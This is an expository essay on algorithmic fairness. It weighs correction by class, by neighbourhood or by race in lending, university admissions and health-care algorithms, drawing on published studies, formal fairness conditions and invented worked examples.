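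Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but that using race helps to entrench racial categories. They propose that the system look for segregation itself. It would add up the traits of the residents in each small area, including appearance (perhaps from photographs), class and national origin. It would then find the combination of traits that varies most from area to area, which statisticians call the first principal component, and group individuals by their value on it. An ordinary fairness correction could use those groups instead of recorded race. They suggest a similar procedure for social networks, and say that they have tested neither.

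The paper only partly supports correcting by class. Its inferred groups are meant to resemble races, and a lender would have to collect photographs and ancestry to form them, which many applicants would mind more than ticking a box for race. Instability is also a problem for neighbourhood measures, because officials choose what goes into a deprivation index and where one area ends and the next begins. And people discriminate according to the race they assign to someone, however arbitrary that category's history. It seems easier to accept the paper's more modest recommendation that anyone who uses racial data should record who assigned the category, when, and in what circumstances.

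### Ranking people within their circumstances

Kahlenberg's test does not determine how much credit an obstacle deserves. The economist John Roemer proposed a rule that avoids assigning points to each obstacle. He groups people into types by circumstances they did not choose and measures each person's effort by their rank within their type. He compares people only within a type because circumstances affect effort, as when a student with a quiet room tends to study more.

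Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turned this into a condition that an algorithm can meet or fail. Let c be a person's type and π their rank within it, from 0 to 1. The decisions must give people of the same rank the same distribution of benefits, whatever their type. For a simple yes or no, with D = 1 for approval as before, this means

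Pr(D = 1 | c, π) = Pr(D = 1 | c′, π)

for every rank π and any two types c and c′. Suppose the best tenth of applicants score above 1,150 in a poor district and above 1,400 in a rich one. Roemer's rule treats the two tenths as having made the same effort, so a university that admits one must admit the other. Texas does roughly this when it guarantees university places to the top students of each high school.

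*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) says the rule creates "an apples and oranges problem", because it ranks people separately and then has to treat equal ranks as equivalent. Treating equal ranks as equivalent is reasonable if the two districts differ only in circumstances. The rule is also demanding for lenders, who would have to approve the top tenth of poor applicants even if those applicants were much more likely to default than rich applicants they refused.

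The definition does not specify class as the relevant circumstance. A regulator could define the types by race, and the same equation would then require a racial correction. Roemer's rule shows how to correct for class once someone has decided to do so.

### Two regions and a quota

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) give reasons for looking at places. They think fairness research has concentrated on discrimination against groups and neglected the surroundings that hold people back. They call features of those surroundings social determinants if they meet three conditions. A social determinant must describe a context that many people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school, rather than an individual. Social forces such as public spending must substantially shape how it varies. And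 if it is an average over people, the group's boundaries must be set externally, not by the characteristics of the people in it.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area passes all three tests. The postcode itself fails because it is only a label, which a government cannot improve in the way it can improve the area's schools. Household income and wealth do not seem to qualify either, because they describe a family and not its surroundings. The paper therefore lends more support to neighbourhood measures than to class in Kahlenberg's sense. The racial make-up of a postcode area counts as a social determinant, but race itself does not. Nor does the racial make-up of a district on the old redlining maps, because the mapmakers drew those boundaries by race.

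The paper's main argument uses a model of college admissions. Applicants live in a poor or a rich region, and minority applicants make up a larger share of the poor one. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared, meaning that the share of them who reach any given score is at least as large as in the poor region. The model assumes that preparation does not depend on race within a region, which may not hold in real data. A selective college has fewer places than applicants and reserves a quota for the minority group.

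Suppose there are 200 minority applicants, 800 others and 100 places. The minority group's population share would be 20 places. A quota at 1.5 times that share reserves 30, so the college admits 30 of 200 minority applicants (15 percent) and 70 of 800 others (8.75 percent). Let P(s) and R(s) be the shares of applicants in the poor and the rich region who score at least s. According to the theorem, non-minority applicants from the poor region face a higher cut-off than minority applicants from the rich region unless, at some score s,

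R(s) / P(s) ≥ 15 / 8.75 ≈ 1.71

Tang and colleagues conclude that, paradoxically, the quota is less likely to burden poor non-minority applicants when regional injustice is severe and more likely to burden them as it eases, because a wide gap between the regions makes the condition easier to meet. A larger quota raises the number on the right, which also makes the burden more likely.

The result is puzzling if one pictures an ordinary quota with one cut-off for each group, because the minority group then always gets the lower cut-off in both regions, however unequal the regions are. The proof instead uses four cut-offs, one for each group in each region, and sets them so that each group's admission rate is the same in both regions. The quota does not require this, since it fixes only the totals of 30 and 70. The proof in effect adds Roemer's rule, with region as the type, within each racial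 group.

Some invented regional figures, consistent with the model's assumptions, show how much this matters.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted with one cut-off per group | Admitted with four cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 160 | 20 (12.5%) | 24 (15%) |
| Minority, rich region | 40 | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) |
| Others, poor region | 400 | 20 (5%) | 35 (8.75%) |
| Others, rich region | 400 | 50 (12.5%) | 35 (8.75%) |
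| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

With four cut-offs, the college admits the best 8.75 percent of non-minority applicants from the poor region and the best 15 percent of minority applicants from the rich region. Suppose 18 percent of rich-region applicants reach the score that 8.75 percent of poor-region applicants reach. The best 15 percent in the rich region then have to score higher than that, so non-minority applicants from the poor region face the lower cut-off. If only 12 percent of rich-region applicants reached that score, those poor-region applicants would face the higher cut-off. Which group faces the higher cut-off therefore depends on the ratio of the two regions' shares at that score. The theorem uses the largest ratio at any score, so meeting its condition is necessary to avoid the burden but not sufficient.

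The paradox therefore depends on the college already lowering its cut-off for the poor region. As the gap between the regions widens, this regional concession grows until it outweighs the racial one. An ordinary quota makes no such concession, and it gives advocates of correcting by class a simpler and stronger example. In the poor region, where both groups are assumed to be equally well prepared, it admits 12.5 percent of minority applicants and 5 percent of the rest.

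That 5 percent is due more to poor preparation than to the quota, though. With a single cut-off for everybody, only about 6 percent of the poor region's non-minority applicants would get in, assuming the shares reaching each score rise evenly between the two cut-offs in the table.

The paper's appendix compares two other policies. A percentage plan, which admits the same share of each region, moves places from the rich region to the poor one without regard to race. In the example it would admit a tenth of every group, including 20 minority applicants, compared with about 16 under a single cut-off and 30 under the quota. It achieves demographic parity only because the model assumes that race has no effect within a region. The other policy adds weight to minority applicants' scores. Under further assumptions about the distribution of scores, Tang and colleagues prove that when places are scarce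 and the added weight is moderate, this policy raises minority applicants' chances more in the rich region than in the poor one, which is close to Fishkin's point.

### Census incomes and breast screening

Tang and colleagues used 2023 census data on African American women in California to show that disadvantage varies within a group. They sorted the areas where these women lived, each with at least 100,000 residents, by an area deprivation index. The women's median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived.

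That is a twofold difference between people whom an audit by race and sex would put in the same group. Some of the difference arises because deprivation indices use residents' incomes to rank areas. The comparison also leaves out white women in the same areas, so it can show that grouping people by race misses large differences, but not that grouping them by neighbourhood would capture the differences that race captures.

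They also tested what happens when a developer equalises favourable predictions across races but ignores place. They used a model built from decision trees to predict people's incomes from census data. With the deprivation index among its features, the model had a gap of 14.8 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates of favourable predictions. Enforcing demographic parity cut the gap to 2.5 points overall, but within the most deprived areas it was still 12.9 points, with Asian people receiving the lowest rate. Including the index as a predictor did not reduce the original racial gap in this model, which was 14.0 points without it, but grouping the results by deprivation revealed gaps that were not visible in the overall figure.

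The medical evidence concerns people outside the usual protected groups. Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from OSF HealthCare, an American hospital network that serves cities and countryside. Among white women, the average age at first screening differed by more than three years between the least and the most deprived areas, and the median by nearly five. The network uses the same screening guideline in all its regions, so differing guidelines cannot explain the gap. Distance, transport and access to care might explain it, though an older population in poor areas could also account for part of it.

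They then simulated 100,000 people in each of two regions, using national cancer rates, and gave 10,000 screenings to the poor region. These screenings caught 1,367 cancers early when people were first screened at the ages recorded in the poor areas, and 1,461, about 7 percent more, when they were first screened at the ages recorded in the rich areas. Tang and colleagues make no causal claim, and the simulation does not cover what would persuade or enable women to come earlier. The gap among white women is the more useful finding here, because an audit by race alone could not have detected it.

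### Socio-Economic Parity

A fairness measure can include class directly. Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, propose one that divides people by privilege as well as by protected group. Let W be a measure of privilege, t the level above which a person counts as privileged, and G the protected group. In its simplified form, Socio-Economic Parity requires that

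|Pr(D = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | W < t, G = g)| ≤ ε

for every group g. The approval rate among the less privileged members of each group must lie within a small tolerance ε of the rate for everyone. The full version adds effort. Less privileged people who make more effort should do at least as well as those who make less, with a weight that rises with effort. Mistaken approvals should also be no more common among the privileged than, after weighting, among hard-working people without privilege.

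When few people count as privileged, the simplified formula can allow a large gap in approval rates between them and everyone else. Suppose they make up 5 percent of the population, and the other 95 percent have the same approval rate in every group. The overall rate then differs from the rate for that 95 percent by only a twentieth of the gap. A tolerance of one percentage point would allow a gap of 20 points, and a tolerance of five points would allow any gap.

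Roy and colleagues tested a stricter form of the full version, one that applies within each occupation. They used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and treated a prediction of high income as a favourable decision. The protected attribute was sex, not race. They classed people in the top 5 percent for capital gains, the profits from selling assets, as privileged, and people who worked more hours a week than the average for their sex as making high effort.

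Researchers began with a model that equalised favourable predictions between men and women within each occupation. The model gave favourable predictions to 86 percent of privileged women and 22 percent of other women, and to 90 percent of privileged men and 24 percent of other men. Equalising by sex had left the gap between wealth groups almost unchanged, as advocates of class-based correction would expect.

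The new measure raised the rate for hard-working women without privilege from 35 to 56 percent, while overall rates stayed close, at 28 percent for men and 24 percent for women. But the model also wrongly predicted a high income for 47 percent of the hard-working, less privileged women who earned $50,000 or less. Roy and colleagues regard this as positive action for people who deserve it. If the model were predicting repayment to decide on loans, the same error rate would mean approving nearly half of the women in that group who were going to default. The corresponding error rate for privileged women was even higher, at 58 percent, so the requirement that privilege should not bring more mistaken approvals is met only if the weights for effort make up the difference.

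Capital gains and hours of work are poor measures of privilege and effort. Capital gains record what someone made from selling assets in a given period, so a rich family that sold nothing is classed as unprivileged, along with everyone else in the lower 95 percent, from cleaners to comfortable professionals. Hours of work depend on health, childcare and what employers offer. A woman whose employer gives her only 20 hours a week has not necessarily made less effort than one who works 50, which is why Roemer refused to compare effort across circumstances. Using averages for each sex corrects only a little of this. Both measures are also tied to the outcome, since longer hours and capital gains usually mean more income. Roy and colleagues say they chose these measures as illustrations and that each application needs its own.

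### The race data these proposals keep

Socio-Economic Parity still includes the protected group, G, in its formula, and in the test poor men gained much less than poor women. Among hard-working people without privilege, women had received favourable predictions 0.98 times as often as men. Under the new measure, they received them 2.1 times as often. A poor man who worked long hours could make the same complaint that advocates of class-based correction make on behalf of poor white applicants under a racial quota.

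Tang and colleagues want auditors to compare outcomes across racial groups as well as across areas with different levels of deprivation. They also warn against "proxy laundering", in which an institution picks a neighbourhood measure because it tracks race and then claims to be neutral. Their safeguards include a rule that social determinants should be used to audit places, not to decide individual cases, unless there is a clear, documented justification. A bank that lowered its cut-off for applicants from deprived postcodes would need such a justification, so the paper supports class-based correction less strongly than its criticism of racial quotas suggests.

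Kahlenberg goes furthest towards removing race from decisions, but he would still keep records of it. In 1996 he defended the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires employers to show a business need for a hiring practice that produces a racial imbalance. He wrote that nobody could enforce that law if the government stopped collecting data on race.

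## The case for correcting by race

Supporters of race-based correction think that Kahlenberg's proposal to keep race out of decisions ignores the most useful fact about an applicant. If a bank wants to narrow the gap between its Black and white approval rates, an applicant's race determines which rate they count towards. Any substitute, such as income or postcode, helps some applicants who aren't Black and misses some who are.

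How many Black applicants a correction by income misses depends on who is close to the cut-off. In *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (2025), the economist Eric Zitzewitz reports figures on people who applied to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) between 2004 and 2006. Black applicants made up 6.0 percent of those with family incomes below $40,000 and 2.8 percent of those who reported $100,000 or more or gave no income. Among applicants who scored 640 to 660 on the SAT maths section, the shares were 2.2 and 2.1 percent, so favouring low incomes at that score would hardly have changed the Black share of those admitted. It would have done more for Hispanic and Native American applicants, who made up 12.5 percent of the low-income group at that score and 7.8 percent of the other group.

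### Why accuracy favours separate cut-offs

There is also a mathematical argument for using race. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, looked for the decision rule that makes the fewest mistakes while keeping the approval rates of two groups equal, or within a set distance of each other. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the bank knows, including the applicant's group, and let D = 1 mean approval as before. Accuracy goes up whenever this average does:

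E[D · (p − 0.5)]

Approving someone with an 80 percent chance of repaying adds 0.3 to the sum behind the average, and approving someone with a 40 percent chance subtracts 0.1. Suppose the parity goal fixes how many people the bank approves in each group. If the bank approves someone with a 60 percent chance and refuses someone from the same group with a 70 percent chance, swapping them raises the sum without changing either group's approval rate. When no such swap is left, the bank is approving the people most likely to repay in each group, so it has one cut-off per group.

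A rule that ignores race can't beat the best rule that uses it, because a bank that knows applicants' race could always choose to apply the race-blind rule. The proof also works if wrong approvals cost more than wrong refusals, if the number of loans is fixed, or if the bank promises not to refuse any member of the disadvantaged group whom it would have approved without the correction.

The proof assumes that the bank knows each person's true chance of repaying, and Lipton and colleagues accept that unrepresentative data can make estimates of that chance poor. It also assumes equal approval rates as the goal, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that goal is mistaken.

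This rule uses race both to help estimate p and to set the cut-off, and the two uses can have opposite effects. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that a risk model with race and gender among its features would remove the gaps in pricing between equally creditworthy groups, but would also lower approvals of Black borrowers by three percentage points. A lender that wanted to approve more Black applicants would therefore need the separate cut-off as well as the better estimate. American credit law prohibits such a model.

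Some designers care more about equal error rates than equal approval rates, and many want a mixture of accuracy and fairness. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, proved that excluding group identity makes all of these designers worse off if the other features are "group-balanced". *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) defines features as group-balanced when each group has a lower error rate than the other under the algorithm that makes the fewest errors for that group. If one group has a higher error rate even under its own best algorithm, perhaps because the features describe it badly, some designers may lose nothing by leaving race out.

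### How a blind model imitates race

Many developers, including Upstart, try to reach parity with a model that uses race only in training. This approach is attractive partly for legal reasons. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the scholar Deborah Hellman's view that using race to choose a model's other inputs is not necessarily unlawful treatment by race.

Such a model must still approve more people from one group, but can identify them only through other features. If those features reveal race completely, a flexible enough model can exactly reproduce separate cut-offs for each group. Lipton and colleagues think this should be no less suspect in law than using race openly. If the features reveal race only in part, the model favours people who resemble typical members of the group.

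Lipton and colleagues show this with simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. The employer had hired only on work experience, which averaged about five years for the women and eleven for the men. The women also had longer hair, which the employer had ignored. A standard method of this kind nearly equalised the two hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than twelve years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

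Hair length is a deliberately silly feature, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the most accurate prediction that satisfies demographic parity when the model can't use the group label. It depends on only two quantities. One is the expected outcome given the person's features, x. The other is proportional to

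Pr(G = a | x) / Pr(G = a) − Pr(G = b | x) / Pr(G = b)

which measures how strongly those features suggest group a rather than group b. The best blind model therefore guesses each person's group and adjusts the prediction to fit the guess. In general it also changes the order of people within a group.

If the model can use the race label, the order within each group stays the same. The model finds a person's percentile in their own group and gives them the average of the groups' scores at that percentile. This is close to Roemer's rule with race as the type. The result for blind models covers only two groups, with accuracy measured by squared error.

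### Eight applicants

In an invented example, a bank can make four loans and wants two to go to white applicants and two to Black applicants. It can use separate cut-offs, 80 percent for white applicants and 65 percent for Black applicants. Or it can ignore race and add a bonus to the score of anyone from a deprived area. The smallest whole-number bonus that gives each group two loans is 24 points.

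| Applicant | Race | Deprived area | Chance of repaying | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs | Area bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | No | 90% | Loan | Loan | Loan |
| B | White | No | 85% | Loan | Loan | – |
| C | White | No | 78% | Loan | – | – |
| D | Black | No | 75% | Loan | Loan | – |
| E | White | Yes | 66% | – | – | Loan |
| F | Black | Yes | 65% | – | Loan | Loan |
| G | Black | Yes | 62% | – | – | Loan |
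| H | Black | Yes | 40% | – | – | – |
| Expected repayments | | | | 3.28 | 3.15 | 2.83 |

D has the clearest complaint. She is the strongest Black applicant and would have got a loan without any correction, but she lives in a comfortable area, so the bonus gives her place to someone else. B, who is white, also loses a loan, and E, who is white and much less likely to repay than B, gets one. E's loan is a waste for a bank that cares only about the racial gap, though Kahlenberg might well consider it the best result of the bonus.

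A smaller bonus of 11 points would be worse, because the bank would lend to A, B, C and E and to no Black applicant, even though three of the four Black applicants live in deprived areas and only one of the four white applicants does. The results change more abruptly with eight applicants than they would with eight thousand, but in a group of any size a bonus first helps those just below the cut-off, and here the first person it helps is white.

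### The test on real applicants

Lipton and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then trained one model on the altered records without correction, and another with the same blind method as before. In the test half of the data, the blind method rejected 43 students whom the uncorrected model had accepted. Five were women whose records looked more like men's in features such as country and field of interest.

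Five is a small number, and the features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The blind method also achieved little. Under the uncorrected model, women got in at 71.4 percent of the men's rate, and the blind method could raise this to at most 77.6 percent. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and to roughly full parity with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On American census data used to predict high incomes, the disadvantaged sex received favourable predictions at 29 percent of the other's rate under the blind method and at 52.9 percent with separate cut-offs, again with the same accuracy.

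Lipton and colleagues say that some of the blind method's weakness comes from the approximations in that particular technique. All their tests used sex or marital status, rather than race, as the protected feature. How far race-blind models fall short depends on how well their features predict race, and in a segregated country a postcode may predict it fairly well.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that a blind admissions model favours applicants in fields that women have usually chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants in machine learning, where most students are men. This gives a woman considering machine learning a reason to avoid it, so the correction may preserve the imbalance it was supposed to reduce.

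### What economists found about colour-blind preferences

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did, because several American states had banned racial preferences in university admissions. Chan and Eyster (1999), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality*, modelled a college with a fixed number of places and applicants from two groups with different average qualifications. The college values both ability and diversity. If it can use race, it admits the best-qualified people from each group. Under a ban, it still wants diversity and gets some by admitting people partly at random, which lets in weaker candidates from both groups. In the model, a ban always reduces diversity and may also lower the average quality of those admitted. The American Economic Review published the final version of the paper in 2003.

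It seems odd that a college would hold a lottery. The result comes from an assumption that a higher score can never reduce an applicant's chance of admission. Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, dropped it. They showed that the college would then admit everyone with a score θ for which

θ + μ · b(θ) > k

where b(θ) is the share of applicants with that score who are Black, μ is the weight needed to reach the diversity target, and k depends on the number of places. This has the same two ingredients as Divol and Gaucher's formula, a measure of merit and a guess at race. Except in freak cases, the best colour-blind rule must admit some people while refusing others of the same race with higher scores.

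In Ray and Sethi's example, 40 percent of applicants are Black, the college admits a quarter of all applicants, and it wants a fifth of those admitted to be Black. Scores average 0 among Black applicants and 1.6 among white applicants.

| Policy | Who gets in | Black share | Average score | Black average | White average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Scores above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
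| Separate cut-offs | Black above 0.81, white above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Best colour-blind rule | Scores from 0.07 to 0.30, or above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Lottery | Scores above 2.13, and 14% of those from −0.92 to 2.13 | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

The best colour-blind rule admits applicants who score about 0.2, because roughly four in five at that level are Black, and rejects everyone who scores 1. It reduces the average score three times as much as separate cut-offs do. It also leaves a much wider gap between Black and white students, which Ray and Sethi fear would reinforce stereotypes. A college could not announce such a rule, but it could approximate one by recruiting from elite schools and from weak, segregated ones while ignoring those in between.

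The example exaggerates the drawback, because the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart and the college knows only one score for each applicant. Real colleges also know about applicants' families and neighbourhoods, so they can find Black applicants without looking for low scores.

Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006; journal version 2008), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, used data on students at several selective colleges to estimate the loss from making a racial preference colour-blind. In their model, a college that can't use race gives less weight to academic traits that predict performance and more to social traits that predict race. They concluded that the loss was about as large as the loss from ignoring standardised test scores. According to Zitzewitz's summary of their work, a colour-blind preference causes about three times the loss of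 an open one. Fryer, Loury and Yuret assumed that applicants' traits stay the same, so their estimate leaves out any change in how students prepare once they learn what colleges reward. Their data also cover students who enrolled, who may differ from the wider pool of applicants.

Zitzewitz's own simulation for UCLA used applicants to its College of Letters and Science. With no racial preference, 1.84 percent of those admitted would have been Black and the average SAT score would have been 2011 out of 2400. An open racial preference that raised the Black share to 3.71 percent lowered the average to 2003. A preference for applicants whose scores, schools and family backgrounds suggested they were likely to be Black produced the same Black share but lowered the average to 1867. It also raised the Hispanic and Native American share from 13.4 to 25.6 percent, although the target was only for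 Black students.

Zitzewitz estimates that the loss from the colour-blind version is closer to 15 times the loss from the open one. On test scores, the ratio falls to roughly seven if the college starts with no preference for poorer applicants. But his simulation supports Fryer and colleagues' comparison of the colour-blind preference with ignoring test scores. On his overall index of applicants' strength, the colour-blind preference scored 2.56, and an open racial preference without test scores scored 2.48.

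Most of the gap between three times and 15 times seems to come from neighbourhood data. Fryer and colleagues let the college use the racial make-up of an applicant's postcode, which supplied most of the power to predict race. Zitzewitz left postcodes out because he expects courts to reject such a close proxy. A neighbourhood measure can therefore be a fairly efficient substitute for race, but only because it tracks race so closely.

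### What universities did under a ban

UCLA has been unable to use open racial preferences since the class that entered in 1998. After protests over low Black enrolment in 2006, it replaced separate ratings for academic record and hardship with a single "holistic" judgement of each file. The Black share of those admitted rose from 2.3 to 3.7 percent. UCLA gave much less weight to test scores, low family income and low parental education, and slightly more to grades and to attending a weak school. Black applicants' chances of admission rose further relative to those of other applicants with similar recorded characteristics, so the new process probably did not work only through proxies for race.

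Zitzewitz estimates that the change altered about five times as many decisions as directly transferring places between groups would have, mostly by replacing applicants with others of the same race. The chance of admission fell by 14 percentage points for Black applicants who scored 2100 to 2190 on the SAT and whose parents had no education beyond high school. Zitzewitz also found that, judged by UCLA's own earlier priorities, achieving the gain in minority admissions this way involved a loss four to five times as large as moving the places directly would have.

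The state's public law schools faced the same ban. Yagan (2012), in *Law School Admissions Under the UC Affirmative Action Ban*, used 17 years of applications and adjusted for changes in who applied. The admission rate for Black applicants fell from 61 to 31 percent. It would have fallen to 8 percent if the schools had held them to the standards they applied to white applicants. Diversity fell, as Chan and Eyster had predicted, but the schools found ways to keep part of it.

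### Crude categories

Benthall and Haynes objected that racial categories are unstable. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree, and add that "race" can mean the box a person ticks, the race that strangers see, the race a person believes others see, or physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and they can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who lost a job or went to prison became more likely to report a darker racial identity in surveys.

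Even so, they call it "a grave error" to replace race with categories that an algorithm infers from segregation, as Benthall and Haynes propose. People sort each other by race, however the categories arose. A landlord who turns away Black tenants acts on the race he sees, whatever category an algorithm would put them in. On this view, it is better to choose a measure of race that fits the harm being studied. Race as others perceive it suits a study of discrimination, and the race marked on a form may suit a study of disease rates.

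This is a good defence of collecting racial data, but it gives less support to racial cut-offs. Hanna and colleagues criticise parity measures for treating all groups as interchangeable, and they value racial categories mainly for examining results afterwards. The accuracy argument also depends on recording each applicant's race correctly. A bank that guessed race from surnames and addresses, as Relman Colfax did for its audit, would itself be using a proxy and would apply the white cut-off to some Black applicants. If it asked applicants their race instead, some would have a reason to lie.

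### Equal scores, unequal treatment

In the table of eight, a lender using separate cut-offs refuses C, who has a 78 percent chance of repaying, and accepts F, who has a 65 percent chance. C can fairly say that he was refused because he is white. But the lender would also refuse him under the area bonus, along with B at 85 percent, while accepting G at 62. If two groups have different scores, any rule that equalises their approval rates has to pass over some higher scorers in one group for lower scorers in the other. Separate cut-offs at least put the highest scorers in each group first, and they let the public see how large the concession is.

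That reply works against someone who wants parity by other means, but not against someone who thinks the bank shouldn't aim for parity at all, or who objects to official decisions based on race whatever they achieve. Lipton and colleagues accept that a racial cut-off may correct for past discrimination in one setting and discriminate in another, and they mention Asian applicants to American universities as a hard case.

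The losses from requiring racial balance also vary by setting. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents due in court and $10,000 to spend on free rides. Black residents lived further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The plan that got the most people to court produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30 percent of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produced 710. Many people would accept 20 fewer appearances for that balance, but fewer would accept equal screening rates for diabetes, which would deny tests to Asian patients who need them.

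### Who gets the places

Fishkin complained that racial preferences go to the better-off members of a group. This follows from the proof, because separate cut-offs select the highest scorers in each group. Supporters can reply, much as Tollett did, that D in the table is as much a member of the disadvantaged group as H is.

They can also point out that proxies for race do not always favour the poor. At UCLA, Black applicants with high scores and little-educated parents fared worse, while those who scored 1900 to 1990 and had a parent with a graduate degree gained almost nine percentage points. But UCLA had reduced its preference for disadvantaged families at the same time, which no advocate of class-based correction would recommend. In Zitzewitz's simulation, a strictly colour-blind preference admitted students from much more disadvantaged families than an open racial preference did. A university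 that cares about poverty as well as race would have to count that as a gain. The estimates of the losses from using proxies cover academic strength or UCLA's old priorities, so they may give this gain less weight than such a university would.

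## The cases for using neither, for repairing the target, and for using both

Kahlenberg and his opponents disagree about whether poor applicants or Black applicants should get the lower cut-off. Others reject that choice. Some want one standard for everybody, some think the fault is in the model, and some see no reason to give up either race or class.

### One standard for everybody

People who oppose all group-based correction think that a decision about someone should depend on that person's own record. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 1995 that the government must "treat citizens as individuals". In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) call this the anticlassification principle and cite the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who describes it as the idea that judging a woman by her race disregards what is particular to her. Opponents object to a racial rule whether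 it is meant to help or to harm. In the table of eight applicants, C lost his loan because of a racial total, and they believe his complaint stands even though the bank meant to help other people.

The same reasoning applies to stand-ins for race. In that example, the bank could refuse B under the area bonus without looking at B's race, but B lost the loan because the bank had counted borrowers by race and raised the bonus to 24 points to get the count it wanted. This argument is weaker against Kahlenberg, who would presumably favour poor applicants even in a country with only one race. A reasonable test is whether an institution would keep its class preference if the preference did not narrow the racial gap.

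Some critics object to using class as well. Yang and Dobbie cite the law professor Sonja Starr, who argues that sentencing tools discriminate openly when they use demographic or socioeconomic traits. Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, said in 2014 that sentences should reflect the crime and the defendant's own history, not education or neighbourhood. Both worried that poor defendants would get higher risk scores, but the same principle, applied consistently, would also rule out lowering defendants' scores because they are poor.

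There is also a practical argument for a single cut-off. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues included race in their diabetes model and used one cut-off for everyone, the model missed 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with diabetes. Separate cut-offs could bring both rates to 0.7 percent, but, like equal screening rates, they would deny some Asian patients a useful test and give some white patients an unnecessary one.

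That argument assumes accurate scores, but a model that considers only individual predictors may not produce them, as the race-blind diabetes model showed. The philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson makes a moral version of this objection. He argues that racial bias affects what a person's record shows about them, so treating someone as an individual may require paying attention to their race. A defender of the single standard can answer that the remedy is better individual evidence. A blood test would provide that evidence for diabetes, but it is harder to find for a defendant whose arrests depended partly on where the police patrolled.

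Computer scientists have a formal version of the principle, called *individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed. Let d(i, j) measure how much two people differ in the respects that matter. Then

Pr(D = 1 | i) ≈ Pr(D = 1 | j) whenever d(i, j) ≈ 0

Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus object that it is difficult to choose d, the measure of how alike two people are, in an essay reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. If employers have discriminated against some people, those people's records already differ from the records of others who are just as able. Kahlenberg's two applicants both scored 1,300 on the SAT, but they are alike only if the private tutor is ignored. Someone can therefore accept that like cases deserve like treatment and still favour a correction by class.

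### A health programme that predicted cost

Sometimes a racial gap arises because the model predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found an example in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

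The researchers studied insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified themselves as Black and 43,539 as white. For the programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Although the algorithm did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

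The algorithm's target was the next year's medical spending, which it predicted about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score was badly miscalibrated for illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains some of this gap, since insured people may still lack transport or time off work. They think race also matters directly, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

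They then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their targets, and none used race. One target was avoidable cost, which means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of patients at or above the 97th percentile | Share of all costs these patients account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
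|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The larger increase reported in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a different exercise, which measured the size of the disparity rather than the effect of a new target. The researchers took the original algorithm's selections and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients who had narrowly missed selection, until the next white and Black patients in line were equally ill. This procedure uses each patient's race.

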